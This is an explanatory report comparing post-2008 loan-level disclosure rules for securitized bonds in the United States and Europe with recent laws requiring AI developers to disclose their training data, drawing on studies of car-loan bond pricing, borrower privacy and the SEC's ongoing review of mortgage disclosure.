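# What securitization disclosure rules after 2008 teach about training data transparency laws

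## Securitization, training data and why each was thought too opaque

Securitization is pooling loans and selling bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' repayments. Lenders use it to fund mortgages, car loans, credit cards and other lending. In 2007 and 2008, bonds backed by risky American mortgages lost much of their value, and many lawmakers and economists partly blamed how little the buyers knew about the loans. Regulators in the United States and Europe responded by requiring issuers to publish data on each loan and the firms that arrange the deals to keep part of the risk.

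Since 2024 lawmakers have also required AI developers to disclose information about their training data, which is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns. The complaint behind these rules resembles the one about securitization, that the makers know what went into the product and outsiders do not. No published study appears to compare the two sets of rules in full, so the parallels between them are inferences.

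### From borrower to bondholder

A securitization starts with an ordinary loan. The originator, a bank or specialist lender, makes the loan and soon sells it, often at a small profit, to a sponsor, typically an investment bank. The sponsor gathers thousands of loans and sells them to a trust, a legal entity that exists only to hold them and remains separate if the originator or sponsor goes bankrupt. The trust pays for the loans by selling bonds. A servicer collects the borrowers' monthly payments, and the trust passes them to the bondholders.

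Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) traced one such deal in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. New Century Financial, then the second-largest American lender to people with poor credit histories ("subprime" borrowers), made 3,949 mortgage loans worth $881 million in the second quarter of 2006. A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought them and sold them to a trust, which issued bonds in tranches, slices that bear losses in a fixed order. The table groups the 17 tranches.

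| Group | Size | Share of pool | Standard & Poor's rating | Interest above the benchmark rate | Pool losses before a tranche in the group loses principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (5 tranches) | $699.5 million | 79.35% | AAA | 0.07 to 0.24 points | 20.65% |
| Mezzanine (9) | $154.7 million | 17.55% | AA+ to BBB- | 0.30 to 2.05 points | 3.10% to 16.60% |
| Junior (2) | $15.0 million | 1.70% | BB+ and BB | 2.50 points | 1.40% to 2.40% |
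| First-loss (1) | $12.3 million | 1.40% | none | whatever interest is left over | none |

Borrowers in this pool paid 8.30 percent interest on average, while the trust's interest and fees came to about 6.19 percent. The difference of 2.11 points a year could absorb initial losses before they reached bondholders. Any further losses would reduce the first-loss tranche, then the junior tranches, then the mezzanine tranches from the bottom up.

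The mezzanine tranches are thin, so their value is very sensitive to the quality of the loans. The BBB tranche covered pool losses between 3.90 and 5.15 percent, so a rise in losses of 1.25 percentage points could take it from paying in full to being worthless. In August 2007, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected lifetime losses of 8.58 percent of the pool, based on a method from the bank UBS. Leaving aside the interest cushion, losses of that size would wipe out the A- tranche and every tranche with a BBB grade, and would reach the A tranche. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the projection doubled to 17.16 percent, enough to reach the AA+ tranche but not the senior bonds.

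### What each sale lost

The originator is the only firm in the chain that deals with the borrower. It knows how carefully it checked the borrower's income, and it can accept a figure it knows is false. A sponsor can protect itself by inspecting the loans and by demanding written promises about their quality, with a duty on the originator to buy back any loan that breaks them. These promises are worth little if the originator runs out of money. New Century gave 26 of them in the 2006 deal and filed for bankruptcy on 2 April 2007.

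The sponsor in turn knows more about the loans than investors do, so it can sell its bad loans and keep its good ones. Investors could protect themselves by having their asset managers inspect the pool, and Ashcraft and Schuermann suggest that early buyers did so. Other managers, who were falling behind their peers, then copied the purchases without inspecting the loans. Once buyers stopped checking the loans, sponsors had less reason to check them either.

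Investors relied on ratings instead of inspecting the loans. The Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund let its managers buy only bonds rated BBB- or better and required an average rating of at least A. Between the end of 2005 and the end of 2006, its holdings of what appear to be privately issued mortgage bonds, all rated A- or better, rose from $245 million to $740 million, while its holdings of government-backed ones fell from $490 million to $59 million. After the managers' fees, the strategy earned the fund about $2.1 million more than its benchmark.

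Regulation AB, the disclosure rule that took effect in January 2006, required issuers to report only pool-level statistics, meaning averages and distributions for a few traits of the loans. New Century's borrowers, for instance, had an average credit score of 626, and their loans averaged 80.34 percent of the house's value. Neilson, Ryan and colleagues (2021) explain what such figures conceal in *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities*. Suppose two pools of 100 loans each contain 20 borrowers with low credit scores and 20 loans for more than 90 percent of the house's value. In one pool the same 20 loans have both weaknesses; in the other the weaknesses fall on 40 different loans. The first pool is likely to lose more, but the two pools have identical statistics. Analysts call the combination of several weaknesses in one loan "risk layering".

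About 17 percent of the borrowers in New Century's pool had credit scores above 660, which made them look like the safest in the pool. But their loans tended to be larger, to cover more of the house's price and to come with less proof of income, and they were less likely to live in the house. Ashcraft and Schuermann suspected that many were speculators hoping to resell.

Neilson and colleagues report that issuers gave the rating agencies detailed loan data that the public never saw. But the agencies did only limited checks of their own on originators and sponsors, and sponsors, not investors, paid for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's drew 44 percent of its revenue from rating securitizations and similar deals. The agencies published their criteria, but this helped little because investors could not test the models behind them. During the crisis, AAA bonds backed by subprime mortgages from 2006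 lost up to 70 percent of their value, and BBB bonds up to 95 percent, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2014).

It is harder to say how much of this better data would have prevented. Some mortgage issuers provided loan-by-loan data before the crisis, but each used its own format. Sheila Bair, who then headed the agency that insures American bank deposits, later wrote that investors had not looked at the individual loans and had lacked the detail and the time to do so. The SEC cites one study that found buyers of AAA tranches knew less about the loans than buyers of riskier ones, but also another that found investors saw through some of the inflated ratings. Missing data was therefore one cause among several, and more loan data would have changed little if investors had no time to read it.

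### The rules that followed

Ashcraft and Schuermann wanted sponsors or originators to hold the first-loss tranche but doubted that this needed new regulation. Legislators and regulators decided otherwise:

- On 21 July 2010 the United States enacted the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 941 told regulators to make sponsors keep a share of the risk, at least 5 percent, so that they would lose money on bad loans too.
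- Section 942(b) of the same act told the SEC to require data on individual loans wherever investors need it to do their own checking.
- On 24 September 2014 the SEC published Regulation AB II, which put section 942(b) into practice. Since 23 November 2016 issuers of several kinds of publicly registered bonds have had to file standard data fields for every loan. The regulation also ended a rule that had reserved the quickest route to a public sale for bonds with high ratings.
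- In Europe the central banks moved through their own lending. By 2014 both the European Central Bank and the Bank of England required loan-level data on securitized bonds that commercial banks pledged to them as collateral. The EU's Securitisation Regulation, which has applied since January 2019, brought disclosure and risk retention together in one law.

Most of these measures rest on the theory that buyers will do their own analysis if they can see the loans, and that sponsors will choose better loans if they share the losses.

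### Training data and the people who ask about it

A developer builds an AI model by adjusting a large set of numbers until the model predicts its training material well. The first stage, pre-training, uses enormous collections of text and other media, much of it copied from the web by automated crawlers. Later stages use smaller sets, such as worked examples by paid writers, conversations with users or the output of other models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which guides developers under the EU's AI Act, counts all these stages as training. It excludes documents that a finished model uses only while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

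Training data passes through several hands. An author publishes a text, a crawler copies it, somebody compiles the copies into a dataset, and a developer filters and mixes many datasets. By analogy with the loan chain, information can be lost at each step, though here it is likely to be the terms of a licence or a person's consent rather than a borrower's income. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act acknowledges that there is only limited information about where the data comes from.

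Rightsholders, the people and firms that own copyright or similar rights, have the most direct use for information about training data. To enforce their rights, they want to know whether developers used their work and followed the conditions that European law sets for text and data mining. Individuals have a related interest in whether developers used their personal information. Some would object under data protection law, and others would choose a product that does not train on personal data.

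A business customer building a hiring tool on another company's model wants to know whose language and circumstances the training data reflects, so that it can correct for gaps before the tool treats some applicants worse than others. Business customers also want to know whether a developer trained on their employees' conversations with its products, or on the output of a competing model. Researchers want to find a model's limits and check whether test questions were in its training data, which would make the score meaningless. Regulators would use the information to enforce copyright and data protection law, and to judge whether the data is good enough for AI systems in sensitive fields such as health care.

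Only some of these people resemble a bond investor. An investor cares about the pool as a whole, and no single mortgage among 3,949 matters much to the price. But a novelist who suspects that a developer copied her book needs to know whether the dataset contains it, and the dataset's average composition doesn't tell her that. The right amount of detail therefore seems to depend on who is asking.

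### A ladder of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of detail for disclosures, based on what the developer hands over, and matches each purpose with the least disclosure that would serve it.

| Level | What the developer provides | A purpose for which it is the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Description (1a and 1b) | An account of the datasets: size, sources, processing, licences, how and from whom the developer collected them | Learning whether the data includes personal information at all |
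| Membership answers (2a) | A yes or no on whether one given item is in the data | Finding out whether a particular book or person is in it |
| Partial access (2b) | Samples or portions of the data | Judging how well the data represents a population, if the sample is large and random |
| Full access (2c) | The complete dataset for one or more stages of development | Settling that same question without relying on a sample |

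Shen and colleagues report that no current law requires developers to say whether a given item is in their training data. California's training data law and the EU's public summary requirement call only for descriptions of the data. Shen and colleagues argue that such laws fall short in what they specify, how authorities enforce them and what they change.

The less a developer reveals about its training data, the harder its claims are to check. An outsider who can only query a model cannot tell whether a description of its data is true, because the model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it. If the developer denies using a particular text, that is also hard to test without the data. The meaning of "in the data" is unsettled too. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations, and by joining fragments from other texts, a language model can produce word for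 word a passage that was never in its training data.

Securitization rules fit this ladder only roughly. Pool-level statistics correspond to description. Loan-level disclosure doesn't match any rung exactly, because it provides a row of data on every loan, which is far more than a sample, but not the documents behind the loan. An equivalent for training data would be a register with an entry for each work, giving its source and licence but not its text.

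### Six questions for comparing the rules

The same questions can be put to any disclosure rule, whether it covers mortgages or books:

1. Who discloses? A sponsor files data that an originator produced, and an AI developer may depend on a vendor's account of where a dataset came from.
2. To whom? The SEC considered letting issuers keep loan data on websites with restricted access, because strangers might work out who the borrowers were.
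3. In what detail? The ladder gives the range, from a general description to the complete data.
4. Who checks? The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check work by work.
5. What follows if the data is false? An originator may have to buy back a loan, if it is still solvent. A developer that breaks the EU rule risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
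6. How can a firm escape the duty? A sponsor can sell its bonds privately to large institutions, outside the SEC's registration system. A developer, as Shen and colleagues warn, can relabel or reprocess its datasets, or describe them as "publicly available online content" and leave it there.

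## Loan-level disclosure in the United States: car loans and mortgages under one rule

Regulation AB II, the SEC's 2014 rule, requires issuers of bonds backed by car loans or home mortgages to publish a row of data for every loan. Car lenders file the data and still sell bonds to the public at nearly the same pace as before. No private issuer has registered a home-mortgage bond since June 2013, and much of the mortgage industry blames the rule.

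### What an issuer files

Schedule AL lists the required fields, which describe the borrower's credit quality, the property or vehicle securing the loan, and whether the borrower is paying. It covers home mortgages, commercial mortgages, car loans, car leases, debt securities, and bonds that repackage securitized bonds of these kinds. Issuers of bonds backed by credit cards, student loans or equipment loans file no loan-level data.

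The rule has 72 fields for a car loan and up to 270 for a home mortgage, though 165 of the mortgage fields apply only under certain conditions. A lender with a fixed-rate mortgage, for example, skips the fields on rate adjustments. The remaining 105 mortgage fields apply to every home mortgage.

An issuer enters the data in XML, a format that labels every value so that software can read it, and files it on EDGAR, the SEC's free public database. Car-loan issuers usually do so on the day they file a preliminary prospectus or the day before. This prospectus describes the deal but leaves the interest rates on the tranches blank. Investors study the loans and decide what rates they want, and the issuer then files a final prospectus that includes the rates. In 24 car deals that Neilson and colleagues examined, this took 8 days on average and never more than 13. After the sale, the issuer files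 loan data again with its periodic reports, so investors can follow the same loans as borrowers pay or fall behind.

General securities rules let an issuer leave out a fact that it doesn't know and can't reasonably obtain. In 2014 the SEC rejected a broader "provide-or-explain" option, under which an issuer could have skipped any field by giving a reason, because investors would have received different amounts of data from different deals. Separate rules require sponsors to check what they file.

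In January 2015, in the last years of the old rule, Capital Auto Receivables Asset Trust 2015-1 offered bonds backed by 72,383 car loans worth $1.33 billion. Its prospectus gave an average credit score of 632 and an average loan of 106.62 percent of the vehicle's value. The tables in it sorted the loans by only one trait at a time. An investor could work out that 14,749 borrowers had scores below 600 and that 18,106 loans exceeded 120 percent of the car's value, but not how many loans had both weaknesses. That number could have been anywhere from zero to 14,749. An issuer must now file up to 5.2 million loan-level values for a pool of that size, so anyone can count the loans with both.

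### The arithmetic of risk layering

Whether the overlap matters depends on how badly loans with several weaknesses perform. Suppose two pools each contain 1,000 loans of equal size. In each pool, 100 borrowers have low credit scores and 100 loans are too large for the value of the car. The default rates, invented for illustration, are 2 percent for loans with neither flaw, 5 percent for loans with one, and 20 percent for loans with both.

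| | No overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Loans with neither flaw | 800, of which 16 default | 900, of which 18 default |
| Loans with one flaw | 200, of which 10 default | none |
| Loans with both flaws | none | 100, of which 20 default |
| Total defaults | 26 | 38 |

Both pools would report 10 percent low scores and 10 percent oversized loans, yet the second has almost half as many defaults again.

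Between these extremes, expected defaults equal 26 plus 0.12 for each loan that has both flaws. Moving two flaws from separate loans onto one turns two loans that each had a 5 percent chance of default into one with a 20 percent chance and one with a 2 percent chance, which raises expected defaults from 0.10 to 0.22. An investor who assumed that the flaws fell at random would expect about 10 loans with both flaws and 27 defaults, and would badly underprice the risk of the second pool.

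The pools differ in defaults only because the flaws compound. Each flaw alone adds 3 points to the 2 percent base default rate. If both together added 6 points, loans with two flaws would default at 8 percent, and both pools would have 26 defaults. Investors would then learn nothing more about defaults from loan-level data than from pool-level statistics.

Small differences of this kind matter because the lower tranches are thin. If each default costs half the loan, the first pool loses 1.3 percent and the second 1.9 percent. In New Century's 2006 deal, leaving aside the interest cushion, the first-loss tranche would have absorbed all of a 1.3 percent loss. A 1.9 percent loss would have wiped out that tranche and half the principal of the BB tranche above it.

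Real car loans do seem to compound. Neilson and colleagues counted a loan as risk-layered if it had at least three of five warning signs:

- a credit score in the lowest quarter
- a loan in the highest quarter relative to the car's value
- payments in the highest quarter relative to the borrower's income
- a latest payment below the scheduled amount
- no proof of income or employment

Among the 108 car loan deals sold in the first two years after the rule took effect, pools with a larger share of such loans had more defaults, even after the researchers accounted for each pool's averages on all five traits.

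### What the data did for buyers of car-loan bonds

The same researchers tested whether the rule helped investors judge these risks, using bonds issued between June 2013 and November 2018. Only car-loan bonds gave them a clear test, because their issuers had published no loan-level data before November 2016 and had to publish it afterwards. Commercial mortgage issuers had long supplied such data in a format designed by their own trade association, and home-mortgage issuers had stopped registering deals.

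The comparison group was registered bonds that the loan-data rule did not cover, most of them backed by credit cards and the rest by equipment or student loans. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in car-loan bonds with the change in these other bonds. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general shift in the economy. The final sample had 586 deals, including 317 car deals, of which 209 came before the rule took effect and 108 after.

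If investors judge risk well, the deals that pay the widest spreads over a benchmark interest rate should later have the most defaults. The researchers measured defaults as the share of the pool's principal that had been written off six months after the sale. After controlling for the issuer, the period and the deal's structure, they estimated how much of the remaining variation in defaults the initial spreads and ratings explained.

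| Share of remaining variation in defaults accounted for by | Car loans, before | Car loans, after | Other bonds, before | Other bonds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial interest spread | 2% | 19% | 1% | 3% |
| Initial credit rating | 3% | 19% | 1% | 1% |

After the rule, spreads and ratings predicted defaults much better for car-loan bonds, with little change for other bonds. The whole improvement came from pools with above-average risk layering, and the researchers found no effect in the other half of the car deals. Before the rule, risk layering had raised defaults without raising the spreads that investors demanded, so investors apparently could not see it.

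It is less obvious why the ratings improved, because the rating agencies could already get loan data from issuers on request. Analysts at one of the three big agencies told the researchers they had always had what they needed for car deals. Of the three, only Fitch revised its method for rating these bonds after the rule took effect, and it described the new version as substantially unchanged. Neilson and colleagues infer that the agencies took more care once investors could check their work. They have no direct evidence for this, but the timing fits.

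Investors also accepted slightly lower interest. Spreads on car-loan tranches fell by about 0.09 percentage points relative to other bonds, though this result is only weakly statistically significant. On a deal of $844 million, the average loan pool size in the sample, that would save the issuer roughly $0.8 million in the first year.

Buyers of car-loan bonds seem to have priced the loans better, as Congress and the SEC intended. Reformers also hoped that lenders would make safer loans because buyers were watching, but there was no sign of this over two years. Neither the ratings nor the default rates of car-loan bonds improved significantly relative to the other bonds.

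#### How far to trust the result

The main doubt comes from a rise in car-loan defaults. Between the two periods, the average default rate rose by 72 percent for car deals, from 0.25 to 0.43 percent of principal, and by 24 percent for the others. Neilson and colleagues could not find the cause. Borrowers' average credit scores and the size of the loans had not changed, and loans had become smaller relative to the cars' value. If an unrelated shock hit car borrowers, spreads might have looked more informative simply because there were more defaults to predict.

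Several checks weaken this explanation. The difference in default rates stops being significant once the researchers control for the characteristics of the deals. When they repeated the analysis as if the rule had begun two years earlier, the improvement did not appear. In a test that did not use defaults, they found that yields on car-loan bonds in later trading stayed closer to the yields at which the issuer first sold them after the rule took effect. Risk retention took effect on 24 December 2016, a month after the loan-data rule, but it applied to both groups.

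The disclosure explanation therefore looks more likely. Still, a shock that hit only the weakest borrowers could produce a similar pattern, because those borrowers are concentrated in the pools with the most risk layering. The study also covers one kind of loan and follows each pool for only a few months.

Investors did at least download the loan files. EDGAR's download log, which ran until June 2017, covered 24 car deals. On average, 149 internet addresses downloaded a deal's preliminary prospectus before the rates were final, 126 downloaded the loan file and 78 downloaded both. If each investor used a single address, 52 percent of those who downloaded the prospectus (78 of 149) also downloaded the loan file. If those who downloaded only the loan file had read the prospectus from another address, the share was 85 percent (126 of 149). Most of the downloads came within three days of filing.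 These figures are a rough upper limit on actual use, since some investors may have downloaded the data without analyzing it and some of the addresses may have belonged to competitors or data vendors.

#### What the rule cost

Car-loan issuers had opposed the rule in letters to the SEC, arguing that a competitor could work out their credit-scoring models from the published loans or use the data to build its own. They also expected high costs for new computer systems and legal trouble over borrowers' privacy. Seventeen of them wrote jointly that a single loan was "simply immaterial" in such a large pool. But only loan-level data shows how many loans have several weaknesses at once.

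The feared costs did not drive car lenders out of the public market. The sample contains about 5.0 registered car deals a month before the rule and 4.5 a month after it, while the figure for the other bonds fell from 4.2 to 3.9. The slightly larger drop for car loans is consistent with a small deterrent effect. Private sale was an option, since 1,297 of the 1,922 deals in the researchers' starting list, which left out mortgage bonds, were private placements.

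Loan-level disclosure seems to have helped buyers who analyse loans, but it may have hurt holders of the safest bonds, who had no wish to do so. Schmidt and Zhang (2020), whose work Neilson and colleagues cite, found that disclosure made AAA tranches less useful as collateral. They inferred this from the "convenience yield", which is the return that investors give up in exchange for a security they can easily pledge or sell. A common explanation in banking theory is that people accept a very safe bond without question as long as nobody knows more about it than anybody else. Once some traders can study the loans, others worry about trading with someone who knows more than they do.

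### Why home mortgages left the public market

Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, which have government backing, pool home mortgages that meet their standards, and the bonds backed by these pools are exempt from SEC registration. All other home-mortgage bonds are "private-label", and their issuers must either register the sale or use an exemption such as Rule 144A, which allows sales only to large institutions.

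In a concept release, which asks for comment before the agency proposes anything, the SEC (2025) traced the decline of registered private-label deals. There were 52 issuers in 2004. Sales fell to $12.2 billion in 2008 and to zero in 2009. They were $200 million in 2010 and recovered slightly to $4 billion in 2013, then stopped in the third quarter. Only one issuer had sold any of these deals since 2009.

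Issuers continued to sell private-label home-mortgage bonds, with sales of $176.5 billion between January 2017 and May 2018, according to the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body for banks, brokers and asset managers. Issuers seem to have registered none of them, since Neilson and colleagues found no loan-level filings for home mortgages on EDGAR.

Mortgage industry figures put much of the blame on Schedule AL. Michael Bright, who heads the Structured Finance Association, said the schedule had too many fields and issuers could not comply. SIFMA's president, Kenneth Bentsen, told Congress in July 2025 that the data were impossible to produce. A more measured 2019 Treasury report found some fields ambiguous and others hard to fill, particularly for mortgages already several years old, and suggested that the cost might exceed the benefit to investors. Commissioner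 Mark Uyeda, quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Expanding Access to RMBS Markets*, argued that the absence of any registered deals since 2014 "strongly suggests that the Commission's current approach does not work."

The rule cannot have caused the collapse in registered sales, though it may help to explain why issuers have not come back. Sales collapsed between 2008 and 2010, and the last deal came more than a year before the SEC adopted the rule and more than three years before issuers had to comply. The SEC first proposed the rule in 2010, but sales recovered slightly from 2011 to 2013 while the proposal was pending, which is evidence against the idea that issuers left early because they expected the rule.

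The three government-backed bodies are another large part of the explanation. They issued 92 percent of single-family mortgage bonds in 2024. Their bonds trade easily, and some investors believe the government will stand behind all of them. Lenders also had a regulatory reason to prefer these bodies. A consumer protection rule requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay, and for years any mortgage that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy counted as meeting the rule's strictest standard. Four trade groups, including SIFMA, told the SEC in 2020 that this privilege had confined most of the market to the two companies' lending standards. The same groups were asking the SEC to cut the loan-data fields, but they evidently did not think the fields were the only obstacle.

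Buyers of private-label bonds still get loan data, and in Rule 144A deals they often get more than Schedule AL would give them, including property addresses, valuations and details of how the lender assessed the borrower. The trade groups' 2020 letter proposed more than ten credit-score fields where Schedule AL has five, but it also proposed deleting fields on foreclosed loans, losses, mortgage insurance claims and the sums that servicers advance when borrowers miss payments. The groups wrote that issuers often do not collect this information, cannot verify it or do not consider it material. Most of the disputed fields concern what happens after a loan goes bad. Investors might reasonably want that information in later reports even if no issuer has it on the day of the sale.

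The industry's claim that disclosure is impossible is harder to accept, because the securities rules already excuse an issuer from giving facts it cannot reasonably obtain. That exception may be of little help to a lawyer who has to decide what "reasonably" means for 270 fields on thousands of loans. The SEC has now asked issuers to separate the facts that are hard to get from those that are impossible to get.

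Comparing the three loan types suggests a partial answer. For commercial mortgages, the SEC built its fields on codes and definitions the industry already used, and registered deals continued; Neilson and colleagues had 277 of them for one of their checks. Car lenders had fewer fields to fill, and they typically sell loans they made themselves, so they hold the records. Home-mortgage sponsors often buy loans from many originators, sometimes years after the loans were made, and they can turn to a private market whose data format already suits them. No study has tested this, but it is reasonable to infer that a disclosure rule drives away fewer firms when it is based on records they already keep. That would matter for training data laws too, since developers' records of where their data came from vary widely.

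Many institutions limit how much they may hold in privately sold Rule 144A bonds, so some pension and investment money cannot go into private-label mortgages. The public loses more, because outsiders would struggle to study mortgage deals whose files require an access agreement. Neilson and colleagues could do their study because car lenders post their files on an open website.

### Finding the borrower in the data

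The SEC worried that readers of loan-level data might identify the borrowers. Filings leave out names and addresses, but many US county offices publish who bought which house, when and for how much. Suppose county records show that a couple bought a house for $412,000 in May. If the loan file has only one mortgage in that area from that month on a house of that price, that row is the couple's, and it gives information about their credit score, income and debts. Each extra detail in the file reduces the number of rows that could match.

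Location is the most revealing detail, and investors value it. A five-digit zip code shows whether a house stands in a flood plain or an earthquake zone. In 2010 the SEC proposed disclosing only the metropolitan area and reporting credit scores, incomes and debts in ranges. Some investors replied that a metropolitan area was too broad to be useful. Wells Fargo warned that bond prices might fall and borrowers might pay more. Privacy groups, led by the World Privacy Forum, answered that zip codes would let anyone match loans to public property records.

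In February 2014 SEC staff published a memorandum on how outsiders could combine the proposed fields with public records to identify borrowers. They suggested that issuers could instead keep the sensitive data on their own websites and decide who got access. Few commenters liked the idea. Issuers feared becoming liable under privacy laws, and others pointed to the technical risks.

The SEC then tested how often different levels of detail would single out one mortgage in a sample pool. Three-digit zip codes, of which the country had about 900, did not significantly reduce the risk of singling out a loan compared with metropolitan areas. The SEC chose two-digit codes, of which there were fewer than 99, but accepted that a determined reader might still identify some borrowers.

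The SEC also had to deal with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates firms that compile and share information about consumers' credit. Issuers feared that publishing loan data would bring them under that law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law, wrote in August 2014 that neither issuers nor the SEC would count as consumer reporting agencies. Its view depended on the SEC's findings that investors needed the data to do their own checking and that EDGAR was the best place for it. If the SEC now moved the data to private websites, issuers would presumably need a new assurance.

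Issuers in the Rule 144A market use contracts to protect borrowers' privacy. They give investors five-digit zip codes through restricted websites, where users must first click to accept an agreement. SIFMA publishes a model version. The agreement limits how users can use the data, whom they can share it with and whether they can contact borrowers. It also requires them to keep the data secure and treat it as personal information under the law.

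Limiting loan data to a website for approved users protects borrowers better than a public file and gives investors finer detail, but it shuts out everybody else. That is tolerable in a bond deal because the people with money at stake are parties to the agreement. The balance would probably be different for training data. A novelist has no contract with the developer she suspects of copying her work, so a restricted website would help her only if the law gave her a right to use it.

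### The SEC's review since 2025

The SEC had asked about these problems before. In October 2019 its chairman, Jay Clayton, invited comments on why nobody was registering home-mortgage bonds. He received nine letters, only five of which addressed the substance. The SEC issued its concept release on 26 September 2025, with comments due by 1 December. According to SIFMA's *Fixing the Registered Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, the release contains 39 questions.

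The SEC asked whether it should cut or redefine fields, follow the practice of the Rule 144A market, or let issuers answer "not available" more often. It also reopened two ideas it had rejected in 2014, a provide-or-explain rule and letting issuers host sensitive data on their own websites. Separately, it asked about the definition of an asset-backed security, which determines what kinds of deal can use the special registration system.

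The SEC cannot simply drop loan-level disclosure for home mortgages. Section 942(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act still obliges it to require the data investors need to do their own due diligence, in a common format that lets them compare deals. To delete a field, the SEC therefore has to argue that investors can manage without it. A provide-or-explain system would make it harder to keep deals comparable, and the SEC asked commenters how to reconcile such a system with that duty.

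The SEC received 31 comments on its concept release, according to Zimmardi (2025) in *Industry Backs SEC Effort to Revise MBS, ABS Disclosures*. Industry replies were favourable. SIFMA's letter, *Concept Release on Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities Disclosures*, strongly supported the review and the goal of a more active registered market. The Structured Finance Association's *SFA Responds to SEC's Concept Release Pertaining to RMBS and ABS* (2025) describes a letter of 25 November, which drew on the association's working group on mortgage data and set out ways to encourage registered deals while preserving investor protection and borrowers' privacy. Eight trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association, argued in SIFMA's *Joint Trade Letter on Reg AB2 Concept Release* (2025) that a broader private-label market should accompany the administration's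 housing finance reforms.

Investors were less visible as a separate group. SIFMA's asset management arm, whose members buy bonds for clients, signed the joint letter alongside the banks. In earlier rounds, investors had written their own letters asking for more data. The insurer MetLife wrote in 2010 that loan-level information would help investors predict performance, and the investment arm of Prudential wrote in 2014 that pool averages could not reveal risk layering. Asset managers may support the review because they want to buy registered mortgage bonds and currently cannot. They could still want to keep most of the data, and the fields they agree to give up will show whether they do.

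The SEC's staff have also made registration a little easier. In September 2026 they let certain issuers of asset-backed securities submit draft registration statements for private review, as Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026) reports. The issuer must make the drafts public at least 15 days before marketing the bonds to investors. This keeps an issuer's early plans private but doesn't change any of the loan-data fields.

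The SEC has not yet changed the fields themselves. In July 2026 the CRE Finance Council, the trade association for commercial property lending, reported in *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that the federal regulatory agenda now gave October 2026 as the target for a proposal. A month later Securities Law Blog's *The SEC's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) still listed the item at the pre-rule stage, where the next step would be another request for comment. The SEC appears to have published no proposal by early December 2026, so Schedule AL still applies in full to home mortgages, and no private issuer is filing under it.

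## Loan-level disclosure in Europe: the central bank's condition and the EU templates

The European Central Bank (ECB) obtained loan-level data through its lending to commercial banks, without regulating bond sales. It lends against collateral, and in 2013 it began to require data on each loan behind the securitized bonds that banks pledged. A bank that refused could not borrow against those bonds. In 2019 the EU turned this condition into a legal duty covering both public and private deals, and lawmakers are now scaling it back.

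### Why the central bank wanted to see the loans

Banks in the euro area borrow from the ECB through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later. The ECB pays less than the bond is worth, and this gap, the "haircut", protects the ECB if the bank fails and the bond has to be sold. In 2013 the haircut on well-rated securitized bonds was 11 percent (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman 2017, *Enhancing loan quality through transparency*), so a bank could raise about €89 million on a bond worth €100 million.

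When the European market froze in 2009, banks continued to securitize loans but kept the bonds to pledge as collateral to the ECB. They kept about 90 percent of new bonds backed by loans to small and medium-sized firms, and the ECB in effect became the market's main investor.

Securitized bonds made up 28 percent of the collateral the ECB held in 2008, according to GlobalCapital's *Loan-by-loan*. Paul Mercier, an ECB official, spoke of "serious problems" with them. Officials worried most about deals that banks had built to pledge as collateral, which no outside buyer would have examined.

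### How the ECB collected the data

In its first announcement, the ECB (2010) hoped reporting would start within about 18 months. The ECB (2012) later postponed the start by up to two months so that national authorities could amend their rules. Reporting began on 3 January 2013 for home mortgages and small-business loans and on 1 March for commercial mortgages. Car loans, leases and consumer loans followed in January 2014. For each loan type, banks had nine months to fill any gaps.

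Banks sent the data every quarter to the European DataWarehouse, a central database that opened in June 2012. The form for small-business loans had 113 fields on the borrower, the terms of the loan and whether the borrower was paying. Of these, 48 were mandatory. Banks, institutional investors, regulators and rating agencies could access the database, whereas anyone can download American loan files from EDGAR.

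A bank that lacked a value had to enter a code giving the reason. The ECB's *Eligibility requirements* lists the codes as they now apply to another kind of collateral, non-tradable debt backed by pools of bank loans.

| Code | Reason the value is missing |
|---|---|
| ND1 | The bank's lending criteria did not require it, so the bank never collected it |
| ND2 | The bank collected it at application but did not load it into the reporting system |
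| ND3 | The bank holds it in a different system |
| ND4 | The bank has it but can supply it only from a stated month |
| ND5 | It is not relevant at present |
| ND6 | It does not apply in that country |

The DataWarehouse counts the codes in the mandatory fields and gives each deal a score from A1, the only one that meets the standard, to D4. The letter depends on the share of ND1 codes, which mark information the bank never had, and runs from A for none to D for more than 30 percent. The number depends on the combined share of ND2, ND3 and ND4 codes, which mark information the bank could still retrieve, and runs from 1 for none to 4 for more than 40 percent.

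The ECB (2013) softened the rule shortly before the first deadline. From 16 October 2013, mortgage and small-business deals that fell short would lose eligibility if the bank offered neither an explanation nor a plan. The ECB could temporarily accept other deals that fell short, case by case, if the bank adequately explained the shortfall. Under the current limits, a bank may omit up to seven mandatory fields for older loans if those loans make up no more than 7 percent of the pool. A bank whose computer systems do not yet work together, perhaps after a merger, may omit up to five.

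The ECB's system resembles the "provide-or-explain" option that the SEC rejected, but it makes deals easier to compare because a bank must choose its reason for missing data from a fixed list and the ECB limits how much data can be missing. A similar list of reasons could be useful for training data, where a developer might never have recorded a text's licence or might have recorded it and lost the record.

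GlobalCapital's November 2012 article *All bark and no bite* predicted that the ECB would never carry out its threat, because cutting off weak banks could reignite the euro crisis. It also objected that the ECB could check whether a form was complete but not whether it was accurate.

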